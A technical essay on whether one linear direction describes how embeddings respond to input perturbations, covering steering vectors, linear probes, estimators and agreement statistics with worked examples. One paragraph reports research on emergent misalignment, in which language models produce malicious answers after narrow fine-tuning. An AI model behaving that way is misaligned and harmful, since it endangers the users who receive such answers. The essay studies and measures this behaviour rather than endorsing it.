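# Does one linear direction capture how embeddings respond to input perturbations?

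## Embeddings, input perturbations and response vectors

An encoder is a trained neural network that turns an input into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The input may be a sentence, a photograph, or a record of which genes are active in a single cell. The vector is called the input's embedding. Inputs that are similar in the ways that mattered during training usually get embeddings that are close together. Real embeddings are long. For example, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the sentence encoder used in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025), produces 3,072 numbers per sentence.

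People want embeddings mostly because they can reuse them. *Earth Embeddings* (2026) uses satellite data as an example. NASA's archive of Earth science data held 178.7 petabytes in fiscal year 2025 and grew by about 160 terabytes a day, more than most research groups could ever process. An encoder can reduce each image, patch or location to a short vector once, and other people can then use the same vectors for many different predictions without running a large model themselves.

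When many people depend on the same embeddings, it matters how they move when the input changes. If haze over a satellite image, or the word "not" in a sentence, moved every embedding the same way, a single vector would describe the change, and anyone could use it to detect, undo or imitate that change. If the embeddings move in different ways, the single vector is only an average and may describe few of the examples it was computed from.

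### From a changed input to a response vector

An input perturbation is a specified change that an experimenter makes to many examples. Some perturbations vary in strength. For example, *Beyond Perturbation Magnitude* (2026) blurs video and adds noise to audio at several levels. Others are either applied or not, as when *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) inserts "not" into English sentences and "niet" into Dutch ones. Its control, called fuzzing, inserts the same number of tokens (the word-sized pieces a text encoder processes) at the same places without changing the meaning. Almost any edit to a text moves its embedding a little, so the movement after "not" is evidence about negation only to the extent that it differs from the movement after an insertion that preserves the meaning.

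Write f for the encoder, x_i for example number i and T for the perturbation. The response vector of that example is

d_i = f(T(x_i)) − f(x_i)

The response vector is the embedding of the changed input minus the embedding of the original input, coordinate by coordinate. It has as many coordinates as the embedding and gives the distance and direction the embedding moved.

### Length, cosine and projection

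Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder maps each photograph to two numbers, and an experimenter blurs three photographs: a kitchen, a carpet and a street.

| Photograph | Before | After | Response vector | Length | Cosine with the mean | Projection on the mean's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | (1, 1) | (5, 4) | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Carpet | (0, 2) | (5, 2) | (5, 0) | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |
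| Street | (2, 6) | (2, 3) | (0, −3) | 3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Mean | (1, 3) | (4, 3) | (3, 0) | 3 | | |

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so the kitchen's vector has length √(16 + 9) = 5. The effect size is the length of the mean response vector, which is 3 here.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Below, "agreement" means how closely the response vectors of different examples point the same way, which is usually measured by cosine similarity.

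The projection of a movement onto a direction is the part of the movement that lies along it, calculated as the dot product with a vector of length 1 in that direction. The kitchen moved 4 units along the mean's direction and 3 units at right angles to it. The three projections average 3, which equals the effect size, as always happens when projecting onto the mean's own direction.

The mean response is the obvious candidate for a global direction, a single direction fitted over all examples and meant to describe every response vector. It predicts the carpet's response well but the street's badly. Adding the mean response, (3, 0), to the street's original embedding gives (5, 6), which is 4.2 units from the blurred street's actual embedding, while predicting no change would have missed by only 3. The effect size can therefore be respectable even when the mean response predicts some examples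 worse than assuming no change.

The distance an embedding moves is also a poor substitute for the direction it moves in. In *Beyond Perturbation Magnitude*, samples that blur displaced by the same amount had responses that differed in size and even in sign. Each response is a single number, the change in a volume that the method computes, rather than a vector. At the strongest blur, 403 of 878 samples had negative responses.

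Cosines and projections also depend on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that training a language model does not determine this rule. Stretching or shearing the vectors that represent contexts, with a compensating change to the vectors that represent possible next words, changes the cosines but leaves every predicted probability the same. In the example above, shrinking the vertical axis to a third of its size raises the cosine between the kitchen's response and the carpet's from 0.80 to 0.97. The ordinary dot product is easier to justify for systems such as CLIP, which use it to score matches.

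CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that share one embedding space. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed response vectors for negation in this space by subtracting the embedding of "X" from the embedding of "not X" for many objects X. They report a cosine of 0.62 across concepts. This is substantial agreement, since two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But it is also an angle of about 52 degrees, so the response can still vary considerably between concepts.

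The same experiments show that a consistent response vector may have little effect on how images are ranked. Ranking images by "a X" and by "no X" gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94). For the query "no X", images without the object outscored images with it only 11.2% of the time. Negation moves the text embedding in a fairly regular way, but the part of the embedding that represents the object dominates the score.

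### Where the idea of one direction comes from

The idea that one direction can capture a change in input began with word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so adding a single offset seemed to change a word from male to female. Later tests showed that such offsets are much less reliable than the famous examples suggest.

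The linear representation hypothesis generalised this observation to the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal vectors. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Park and colleagues formalised the hypothesis using pairs that differ in only one concept, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses.

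Steering uses the idea to change a language model's behaviour. An engineer takes the difference between the model's activations (the vectors its layers compute) for contrasting prompts and adds it to the activations during generation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the two basic methods. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs.

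### Changing the input, adding a vector, training a classifier

People cite three kinds of experiment as evidence that a concept "is a direction", and a result from one kind often does not carry over to another.

The experimenter may change the input and watch the embedding move. This yields response vectors, and it leaves the encoder's computation alone.

Alternatively, the experimenter may leave the input alone and add a vector to the embedding, or to the activations at some layer inside the model. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes this as replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v is the mean of the paired differences and α sets the strength. Here v is a mean response vector measured at an internal layer, and is called a steering vector. Park and colleagues gave Meta's language model LLaMA-2 the prompt "Long live the" and added a male-to-female vector with increasing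 strength. "Queen" became the most probable next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. Such a result shows that adding the mean vector has the intended effect on the output, but not that the individual differences agreed with one another, since any set of vectors has a mean. Any sufficiently long vector might also disturb the output, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses random vectors of the same length as controls.

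The experimenter may also train a classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from an embedding whether a property is present. The probe only needs a flat boundary that separates most examples with the property from most without it, so it can succeed even when the responses point in different directions. Suppose two examples start on the vertical axis and have responses (4, 3) and (4, −3). The vertical line through 2 on the horizontal axis perfectly separates the embeddings before the perturbation from those after it, yet the cosine between the two responses is only 0.28. A probe can also fail when the responses are identical. If every example moves by exactly (1, 0) but the starting points are scattered over 200 units along the horizontal axis, a probe can hardly beat chance.

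A probe may also pick up something other than the concept. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection in which French text is disproportionately about men, so that a probe for French could learn to respond to maleness. Their theorems connect probes, added vectors and pair differences, but only at the last layer of a language model, as Lee and colleagues stress. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) note that earlier work had found linear separability in many modern vision models, but that separability does not guarantee a consistent direction.

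### Paired and unpaired designs

Everything so far has assumed a paired design, in which the same example appears before and after the perturbation. Text edits, blur and noise allow this because the experimenter has the original and can alter a copy. Subtracting one embedding from the other then cancels whatever the two versions share, such as the sentence's topic or the photograph's layout.

An unpaired design compares two groups whose members are not matched. *Selective Steering* (2026) and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describe the standard version for language models, which averages the activations over prompts that show a feature and subtracts the average over prompts that do not. Without matched pairs to cancel it out, any difference in length or subject between the two sets of prompts also enters the result.

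When both groups contain the same examples, paired and unpaired comparisons give the same mean vector, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. In the table above, (4, 3) − (1, 3) = (3, 0) whether or not we know which blurred photograph came from which original. But an unpaired comparison does not give the individual response vectors, so it cannot directly measure how well they agree.

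*Learning single-cell perturbation responses using neural optimal transport* explains that measuring a cell usually destroys it, so no one can observe the same cell before and after a drug. The paper introduces CellOT, which infers individual responses by optimal transport. This method looks for the way to turn the untreated population into the treated one with the least total movement. *Fast and scalable Wasserstein-1 neural optimal transport solver for single-cell perturbation prediction* also works with unpaired data, using a faster solver.

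Natural photographs raise a milder form of the problem, since no operation turns a photograph of a clean kitchen into one of the same kitchen dirty. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore match images within a regime, their term for a group of images that share a kind of content, such as kitchens or handwritten digits. They pair the embeddings of clean and dirty examples one-to-one so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. This assumes that closeness in the embedding space reflects similarity in everything except the concept under study.

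Matching of this kind can overstate how well the differences agree with their mean. Applied to the three photographs in the table without the true pairs, the least-distance rule matches the kitchen to the blurred carpet, the carpet to the blurred street, and the street to the blurred kitchen. The average cosine with the mean is then 0.90, compared with 0.60 for the true pairs. Three points prove nothing about real data, but the cause is general. The rule selects short differences, partly by discarding movement at right angles to the mean. Matching does not change the mean itself, so the further check by Sonthalia and colleagues, which uses the mean direction from one regime to classify images in another, does not depend on the matching being right.

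For word vectors, the correct pairs are known in advance, so they can be compared with deliberately mismatched ones. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) compares how well the offsets between paired words agree when the pairs are correct, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, and when they are wrong, such as France–London and China–Ottawa. Some of the apparent regularity between countries and capitals arises only because the two classes of words occupy different parts of the space.

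### The question

When the response vectors of many examples to one perturbation are in hand, how much of them can a single global direction describe, and if the answer is "not much", why? There are four main explanations for disagreement:

- **Encoder noise.** Part of each measured response vector does not repeat when someone measures the same example again, and when the true effect is small this part can dominate.
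- **State dependence.** The expected response changes with the example's unperturbed embedding or content, so that dirt may move kitchens one way and carpets another.
- **A linear map that is not a single direction.** One fixed rule, such as a rotation, governs every example and still sends each of them a different way.
- **Nonlinearity in size.** For one example the response is not proportional to the strength of the perturbation, and its direction may turn as the strength grows.

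## What it means for one direction to capture the responses

People who say that one direction captures a change may mean any of three claims, some much stronger than others. Evidence for the weakest is often mistaken for evidence for the strongest.

The most demanding claim is that every example moves by the same vector:

d_i = v for every example i

A perturbation causes a fixed shift if it adds the same vector v to every example's embedding. We can then use v to predict the perturbed embedding of an example x_i as f(x_i) + v, without perturbing x_i.

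A looser claim lets each example move along a common line by its own amount:

d_i = a_i v

Here v has length 1 and a_i is a number specific to example i. We call this a fixed line. It can hold even if blur moves the embedding of a crisp photograph a long way and that of an already blurry one hardly at all. But v alone no longer gives the endpoint, because a_i is also needed. The formula also allows a_i to be negative, so two examples can move in opposite directions and still satisfy it. Saying that the examples "all move the same way" adds the claim that every a_i is positive.

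The weakest claim is that the dot product of the embedding with some vector w predicts an output or a label, such as whether a photograph is blurred. Such a vector can be called a predictive direction. The claim places no constraint on how the embeddings move. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives an example from language models that start to produce malicious answers after narrow fine-tuning. It fits a direction in the original model's activations to predict how evil the fine-tuned model's answers will be. When the prompts were perturbed, for instance by appending a random token, projections onto this direction correlated moderately to strongly with the evilness of the answers, while the distance the activations had moved did not reliably predict it. These correlations don't require the perturbations to have moved the activations in the same way, and the paper acknowledges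 that the underlying structure may not be linear.

### Fitting the direction

For a fixed shift, the best estimate is the mean response, d̄. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved this for steering vectors: among all fixed vectors, the mean of the paired differences leaves the smallest average squared error. The reason fits on one line. For n examples and any candidate v,

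Σ|d_i − v|² = Σ|d_i − d̄|² + n|d̄ − v|²

The first term on the right does not depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = d̄. The theorem assumes only finite means, so it holds even when the responses scatter in all directions. It identifies the best fixed shift but does not guarantee that this shift is good, and Im and Li warn that it may work badly for individual samples.

The natural estimate of a fixed line's direction is the unit vector v that maximizes Σ(d_i · v)², since this leaves the least squared length off the line. This v is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the response vectors d_i. Principal component analysis (PCA) does nearly the same thing, but it normally subtracts the mean first, and here the mean is much of what we want to find. Im and Li point out that if every example moved by the same vector, subtracting the mean would leave no variance and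 the first component would be undefined. With a little noise, the component is defined, but it points in the direction where the noise is largest.

*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a variant that avoids this problem. It centres each pair of embeddings on the pair's midpoint, which turns the response d_i into two vectors, d_i/2 and −d_i/2. These always average to zero, so further centring removes nothing, and the first component is the uncentred singular vector. Its sign is arbitrary, because v and −v describe the same line. *EasySteer* then chooses the sign by checking whether the positive or the negative examples have the larger average projection.

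A classifier's weight vector instead optimises the separation between the embeddings before and after the perturbation, without using the pairing. Fisher's linear discriminant has a simple formula, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* compares with the mean difference:

w ∝ S⁻¹(μ_after − μ_before)

S is the scatter of the embeddings within each group, and the two μ's are the group means. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight on axes along which embeddings vary a lot within each group. Suppose the mean response is (1, 1) and the embeddings within each group have a variance of 1 horizontally and 100 vertically. Then w is proportional to (1, 0.01), which is almost horizontal, although the average example moves diagonally.

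For this reason, a classifier's weight can point in a different direction from the shift even when the shift is exactly the same for every example. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrates this with simulated activations, adding the vector (1, 0) to every example that has the concept and a random distractor to all examples. The classifier's weight tilts away from (1, 0) to suppress the distractor. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that detects it. In its example, the perfect detector for "cat" is perpendicular to the vector that represents "happy", so it need not point along the vector that represents "cat".

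With real activations, the mean difference and the weight of a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) often point in nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two layer by layer and found an average cosine of 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model, 0.98 for compassion in a Qwen model and 0.94 for honesty in Llama. The average was lower, at 0.80, for honesty in Qwen, where the two groups of embeddings overlapped more.

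Im and Li also tested the estimators by steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours on two-option questions, choosing the strength of each vector on separate validation data. The mean difference had the highest accuracy on all seven. For refusal, it reached 90%, compared with 80% for the classifier weight and 64% for PCA of the differences. This is decent evidence that the mean is the best of these vectors to add, but it isn't evidence that the individual responses agree.

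*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a paper on steering a neural network in particle physics, points out that large responses from single pairs can cancel in the mean. It favours looking for a direction along which one set of pairs responds strongly and a comparison set barely responds. This method uses squared responses, so opposite signs do not cancel.

### The share of squared length captured

Once there is a direction, we can ask how much of the movement it accounts for. For a fixed shift the share is

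n|d̄|² / Σ|d_i|²

By the identity above, this is 1 minus the squared error left by the mean response, divided by the squared error left by predicting no change. (An ordinary R² would compare against the mean, which is no use when the mean is the model on trial.) For a fixed line with unit vector v the share is

Σ(d_i · v)² / Σ|d_i|²

Take the blurred kitchen, carpet and street again, with responses (4, 3), (5, 0) and (0, −3). Their squared lengths are 25, 25 and 9, which add up to 59. The mean response is (3, 0), so the fixed shift captures 3 × 9 / 59 = 0.46. Projected onto the mean's direction, the responses are 4, 5 and 0, so the line through the mean captures (16 + 25 + 0) / 59 = 0.69. The other estimators choose other lines:

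| Direction | What it optimises | Unit vector here | Share captured by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response | Squared error of a fixed shift | (1, 0) | 0.69 |
| Top singular vector, uncentred | Squared length along a line | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.78 |
| First component, centred PCA | Variance around the mean response | (0.65, 0.76) | 0.67 |
| Fisher classifier weight | Separation of the groups relative to their scatter | (0.97, −0.24) | 0.58 |

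The uncentred singular vector necessarily captures the most, but the street moves backwards along it by 1.2 units. The classifier weight captures the least, yet it is the only one of the four directions along which a single threshold separates all three blurred photographs from all three originals. The best direction depends on which of the three claims someone wants to make.

The share for a line is at least as large as the share for a shift when both use the mean's direction, and the difference can be as large as 1. For example, the two responses (3, 0) and (−3, 0) give a shift share of 0 and a line share of 1.

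Both numbers weight examples by squared length, so a few large responses can decide the result. Both also tend to be too high in small samples. Any n mutually perpendicular responses of equal length have a shift share of 1/n, so three such responses have a share of 0.33 even though they have nothing in common. Fitting on some examples and scoring on others corrects this, and the share can then be negative. For example, a shift fitted to only the kitchen and the carpet is (4.5, 1.5). It misses the street's response by 6.4 units, more than that response's length of 3 units, so the share is negative.

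Like cosines, both shares depend on the inner product. If we shrink the vertical axis of the example to a third, the share for the shift rises from 0.46 to 0.63 and the share for the line through the mean rises from 0.69 to 0.95. An exact fixed shift or fixed line would survive this kind of rescaling, as would perfect separation by a classifier. Only approximate versions are sensitive to it, but real data provides only approximate versions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* observes that linearity claims differ in which representations they treat as the same, and this is one place where that difference matters in practice.

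### Scoring the endpoint flatters the prediction

Many studies score a prediction by comparing the predicted embedding with the actual embedding after the perturbation. When the change is small relative to the embedding, almost any prediction scores well.

For the street, the mean response was a worse prediction than no change. Yet the cosine between its predicted endpoint, (5, 6), and its actual endpoint, (2, 3), is 0.994, while the cosine between the predicted and actual changes is 0. Predicting no change gives a lower endpoint cosine, 0.965, even though that prediction is closer to the actual endpoint.

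A correlation or R² between predicted and actual endpoints can be high even when the change is predicted badly. The squared error doesn't depend on the starting point x, since (x + predicted change) − (x + actual change) is the error in the change. But these scores compare that error with the spread of the endpoints, most of which was there before the perturbation. If the change accounts for 1% of that spread, predicting no change gives an R² of 99%.

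In *The Delta Gap*, Gao (2026) measured the effect in cell biology, using data from a screen that silenced genes one at a time in a line of leukaemia cells. Each cell's state is its expression profile, a list of the activity levels of 5,000 genes. These are raw measurements with no encoder involved, but the arithmetic is the same. For each silenced gene, Gao averaged the profiles of the cells with that gene silenced and subtracted the average profile of untreated cells to get the change. Gao tested GEARS, a graph neural network that many papers use as their standard comparison, on 509 silenced genes that it had not seen in training.

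The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.977 for profiles but 0.076 for changes. A baseline that predicted the average change from the training data, whichever gene was silenced, reached 0.267 for changes. That baseline is a fixed shift fitted over different perturbations, whereas most of this subject concerns one perturbation applied to different examples.

The endpoint score can mislead about which model is better as well as about how good a model is. When Gao retrained GEARS with a term that rewards predicting the change correctly, the correlation for changes rose to 0.179, but the correlation for expression levels fell slightly, to 0.966. Genes that hardly respond don't fully explain the gap between the two correlations, although the paper's abstract attributes it to them. Among the tenth of genes that responded most, the correlation for expression levels was still about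 0.98, while the correlation for changes was at most about 0.25. The first stays high because highly active genes remain highly active whatever the experimenter silences, a pattern any model can learn.

The gap was much narrower in a second screen, which switched genes on. There the correlation for changes was about 0.55 (the paper's tables give both 0.548 and 0.565). Gao used only 30 cells per condition, so the measured changes are noisy, and some of the shortfall between 0.267 and a perfect score is unavoidable. All the changes also share one untreated average, so any sampling error in it affects every change in the same way and raises the score of a baseline that predicts a common change. I therefore trust the contrast between 0.977 and 0.076 more than any exact measure of how good the baseline is.

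### Directions that work without describing the movement

A linear probe can succeed even when the responses point in very different directions. Suppose that half the examples respond with (1, 10) and the other half with (1, −10), and that all the starting points have horizontal coordinates within 0.4 of zero. A linear classifier that uses only the horizontal coordinate then detects the perturbation perfectly. But the best fixed shift, (1, 0), captures only 1/101, or about 1%, of the responses' squared length. The uncentred top singular vector is vertical and captures the other 99%, but a linear probe along it cannot reliably detect the perturbation, because half the responses go up and half go down.

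Adding a vector can work for similar reasons. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) looked for small, meaningful edits that change an image classifier's decision, for example from "young" to "old". They used a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model whose encoder reduces an image to a short code (typically 512 numbers) and whose decoder turns the code back into a picture. They made small random changes to the code of a single face, recorded the classifier's outputs for the resulting pictures, and trained a small network to predict those outputs. The slope of that network gave them one direction, and they moved the code of every other image along it, searching for a suitable distance for each image separately.

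On one collection of celebrity portraits, this flipped the classifier's decision on age for 96.0% of images and its decision on smiling for 97.5%. On chest X-rays it flipped between 74.7% and 91.4%, depending on the diagnosis. But the visible edits differed from image to image. The age direction changed a woman's skin and the area around her mouth, while for two men it changed mainly the upper lip. Sobieski and Biecek found it hard to name any single attribute that it altered in every picture. This evidence comes from inspecting a handful of examples, though averaged maps of the edits also spread over the eyebrows, mouth and chin.

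In this experiment the codes follow a fixed line because Sobieski and Biecek put them on one. The high flip rate shows that the classifier is sensitive to that line, but not how a person's code would move if the person really aged. The line is also not unique. Directions that they derived from five different source faces flipped 96.4% of images on average and produced visibly different edits. For smiling, three mutually perpendicular directions flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of images.

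### The component along the gradient

Calculus explains why so many directions work. Let ψ be an output computed from an embedding h, such as a classifier's score, and let g be its gradient at h, the vector that gives the slope of ψ along each coordinate. If the embedding moves by a small d, then

ψ(h + d) − ψ(h) ≈ g · d = |g| |d| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the gradient. To first order, any movement at right angles to g leaves the output alone. Any direction that is not quite at right angles to g will change the output if we go far enough along it, and the per-image search of Sobieski and Biecek is a way of going far enough.

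The output can therefore change by the same amount for every example even when the embeddings move differently. A linear classifier has the same g for every example, so if g is horizontal, responses of (1, 10) and (1, −10) have the same effect on the output. If g differs between examples, the same shift can raise the output for some and lower it for others.

*Beyond Perturbation Magnitude* tested the formula directly. The output it studied is the volume mentioned earlier, a function of the three cosines between a clip's text, video and audio embeddings, so the gradient has a closed form. Over 21 combinations of dataset, type of damage and strength, the product g · d explained between 84% and 99.8% of the variance in the size of the response. Among samples that had moved by about the same distance, it identified the larger response 84% to 99% of the time, while distance alone did no better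 than chance. The formula needs the actual damaged embedding, so it can explain a response only after the fact. It is also less accurate for audio, where the movements were larger and the typical error was 18% to 41%.

The first-order formula can predict poorly inside a language model. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and studied when a rewrite turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They computed g · d halfway through Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and used it to predict these failures. It ranked a failure above a non-failure 68% of the time. The model's confidence margin on the original question, which ignores the rewrite, did so 87% of the time. Many layers separate the midpoint from the answer, and the slope at one point is a poor predictor of where a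 sizeable step will end up.

Direction still mattered in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but it differed for each input. At a late layer of the same model, they partly reversed the change a rewrite had caused, using the difference between the original and rewritten versions of that question. This repaired 16 of 37 failures. Vectors of matched size from other questions with the same correct letter worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random vectors never worked. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one of four orderings of the answer options, and none did so in all four. Hu and colleagues conclude that the rewrites share a pattern of vulnerability but not a direction of failure. They did not test whether a vector taken from one ordering would work in another.

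### Claims that can turn out false

"One direction" can mean so many things that some versions of the idea are impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues make this criticism of the linear representation hypothesis in their September 2026 survey. The strong form, that networks represent all features as directions, is testable and has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak form, that networks represent some features as directions, because its defender can reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some".

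They propose that a claim should name a model, a location in the model, a feature and a dataset, because changing any of these can change the result. In one of their examples, linear probes on a network trained to play the board game Othello were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones. Probes on the same network reached 99% when the feature was redefined as whether a disc was the current player's or the opponent's. In another example, GloVe, a set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on the early analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

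Their definition then separates two claims. The first is that the representation forms, meaning that some linear map of the embedding predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. Evidence for this does not establish the second claim, that the model uses the representation, meaning that a specified intervention on it produces the matching change in the model's output.

The proposal makes claims refutable but less general, since a result for one combination may not hold for another model or layer. It is also incomplete for response vectors. Lee and colleagues' condition for a representation to form is a predictive direction in the sense used here (or several at once), and the example with responses of (1, 10) and (1, −10) would meet it with no errors. Anyone making a claim about how embeddings respond to a perturbation therefore also has to specify the perturbation,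 its strength, and whether they are claiming a fixed shift, a fixed line or only a predictive direction.

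## Measuring agreement between examples

Most studies summarize the response vectors of many examples with one average cosine. Different ways of computing that average give values from 0.07 to 0.61 for the three blurred photographs.

### Four statistics

Write d_1, …, d_n for the response vectors of n examples and d̄ for their mean. The statistic that papers on steering and on single cells tend to use is the mean cosine to the mean direction:

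A = (1/n) Σ cos(d_i, d̄)

*Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) uses A to measure how consistently individual cells respond to a genetic perturbation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies A to language models, where d̄ is the steering vector. Cosines don't depend on length, so a perturbation with a very small effect can still have a high A. The single-cell paper therefore reports the effect size, |d̄|, separately.

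The leave-one-out form compares each response with the mean of the others, so no example contributes to the direction it is scored against.

The mean pairwise cosine, C, needs no mean direction. It is the average of cos(d_i, d_j) over all pairs of different examples.

Dividing each response by its own length gives a unit vector, and R is the length of the average of these unit vectors. R is 1 if all the responses point the same way and 0 if the unit vectors cancel out.

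| Statistic | Blurred kitchen, carpet and street | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine to the mean direction, A | (0.80 + 1.00 + 0.00) / 3 | 0.60 |
| Leave-one-out form of A | (0.38 + 1.00 − 0.32) / 3 | 0.35 |
| Mean pairwise cosine, C | (0.80 − 0.60 + 0.00) / 3 | 0.07 |
| Length of the average unit vector, R | length of (0.60, −0.13) | 0.61 |

R and C carry the same information. Let u_i be the response d_i scaled to length 1. Then

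R² = |(1/n) Σ u_i|² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j u_i · u_j

The double sum has n² terms. In n of them a vector meets itself, which gives 1. The other n(n − 1) terms are the pairwise cosines, whose average is C. So

R² = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) C

For the photographs this gives 0.333 + 0.667 × 0.067 = 0.378, which is 0.61 squared. Fournier and colleagues derived the relation for word vectors and showed that R equals the mean cosine between the responses and the direction of their average unit vector. A and R therefore differ only because longer responses have more influence on the direction of d̄.

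R² is also the share of squared length that a fixed shift captures, as in the previous section, once every response has been scaled to length 1. C is computed the same way but leaves out the terms that pair a vector with itself, so the two are nearly equal for large n.

### What a value means

The cosine between two random directions in D dimensions is about 1/√D in size. If we rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's D coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/D.

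In 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, 1/√D is 0.036. A cosine of 0.3 is more than eight times that, and two random directions would almost never have a cosine that large.

If every response has a cosine of 0.3 with some direction, the responses almost certainly have something in common, but that direction describes them badly. It captures only 0.3² = 9% of each response's squared length, and the other 91% lies at right angles to it. Even someone who knew how far to move each example along the direction would miss its actual endpoint by 95% of the distance it moved.

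A mean pairwise cosine of 0.3 is a much stronger result than a typical cosine of 0.3 to the shared direction. With many examples, a pairwise mean of 0.3 gives R = √0.3 ≈ 0.55, and the shared direction captures at least 30% of the squared length of the scaled responses. A typical cosine of 0.3 to the shared direction corresponds to a pairwise mean of only 0.09. When a paper reports "a cosine similarity of 0.3" without naming the statistic, readers face a roughly threefold uncertainty about how much the direction captures.

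Averaging can also hide differences between examples. If 30% of examples follow the direction exactly and the rest move at right angles to it, the mean cosine is again 0.3, even though the direction captures none of the movement in the other 70%.

*Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) includes a measure that could expose such a mixture. Its experiment pastes a red patch on the top-right quadrant of chest X-rays and computes the response vectors in three image encoders. Besides A, C and the variance explained by the leading principal components, it computes the cosines between the residuals, which are the responses minus their mean. The average of these cosines is almost uninformative, since residuals add up to zero and residuals of equal length must have an average cosine of −1/(n − 1). Their spread is informative because two groups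 that deviate from the mean in opposite ways give cosines near 1 and −1, while unstructured scatter gives values near 0.

### Agreement that comes from the method

Scoring an example against a mean that includes it inflates the agreement, because each response contributes to the mean. If the responses are pure noise, C is about 0, and the formula above gives R = 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 examples, 0.14 for 50 and 0.10 for 100. Comparing R with 1/√D can therefore mislead. In 768 dimensions, 1/√D is about 0.04, so an average cosine of 0.10 over a hundred examples looks like solid evidence of agreement, even though noise alone would produce it.

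The leave-one-out form corrects this, averaging about zero for independent noise. It is slightly too low when the responses do agree, because the mean of the remaining examples is itself noisy. If C is 0.01 and n is 100, the responses have a typical cosine of 0.10 to the direction they share, but A is about 0.14 and the leave-one-out form about 0.07. The pairwise mean, C, has neither bias, and readers can compute it from a published R and n as C = (nR² − 1)/(n − 1). If the data contain near-duplicates, such as several paraphrases of one sentence, the leave-one-out form has to leave out the whole group.

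The value 1/√D applies when all directions are equally likely. Real embeddings vary far more along some axes than others, so unrelated differences tend to line up with the same few axes, which makes their cosines larger in magnitude.

*Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) shows that the chance level can be higher than random directions would suggest. For nine encoders, it compared the directions of two linear classifiers of lateral (left–right) position, each fitted to a different representation of the same images. It then refitted one of them on shuffled labels to estimate the cosines expected by chance. With 206 examples and at least 512 dimensions, the 95th percentile of the shuffled cosines lay between 0.09 and 0.17, depending on the encoder. For random directions in 512 dimensions, it would be 0.087. One encoder's actual cosine was −0.145, more than three times 1/√512 in magnitude but still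 within its shuffled range. Uneven variation is a likely reason for the higher chance level, though the small number of examples may contribute.

A realistic chance level for C is easy to get by randomly flipping the sign of each response vector, recomputing C, and repeating this many times. The flips preserve the vectors' lengths and the axes they tend to lie along, and remove only their shared orientation.

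Sign reversal will not detect that a shared component is real but irrelevant. For example, if an edit also shortens every text, all the responses may share a movement due to length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) studied this problem in embeddings of comments, rather than in response vectors. In its simulations, shortening one group's comments by 30% while keeping another's the same length produced a spurious difference in average pairwise cosine between the groups. Comparing texts of similar length was a better remedy than removing directions from the embeddings.

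The same concern applies to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Huang and colleagues subtracted the embeddings of human-written passages from those of machine-written versions with the same meaning, and found a direction that was consistent within datasets, across datasets and across search models. The machine-written versions were often shorter. When Huang and colleagues lengthened them, search models trained on relevance labels still preferred them, so length does not explain the preference. The shared direction should also be tested with the lengthened versions.

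A more general check is to shuffle the pairs, matching each original with the perturbed version of a different example. Shuffling doesn't change the mean response, and any agreement that remains comes from the overall distance between the two groups of embeddings. The true pairs must agree more than the shuffled pairs to show that the perturbation moves individual examples consistently.

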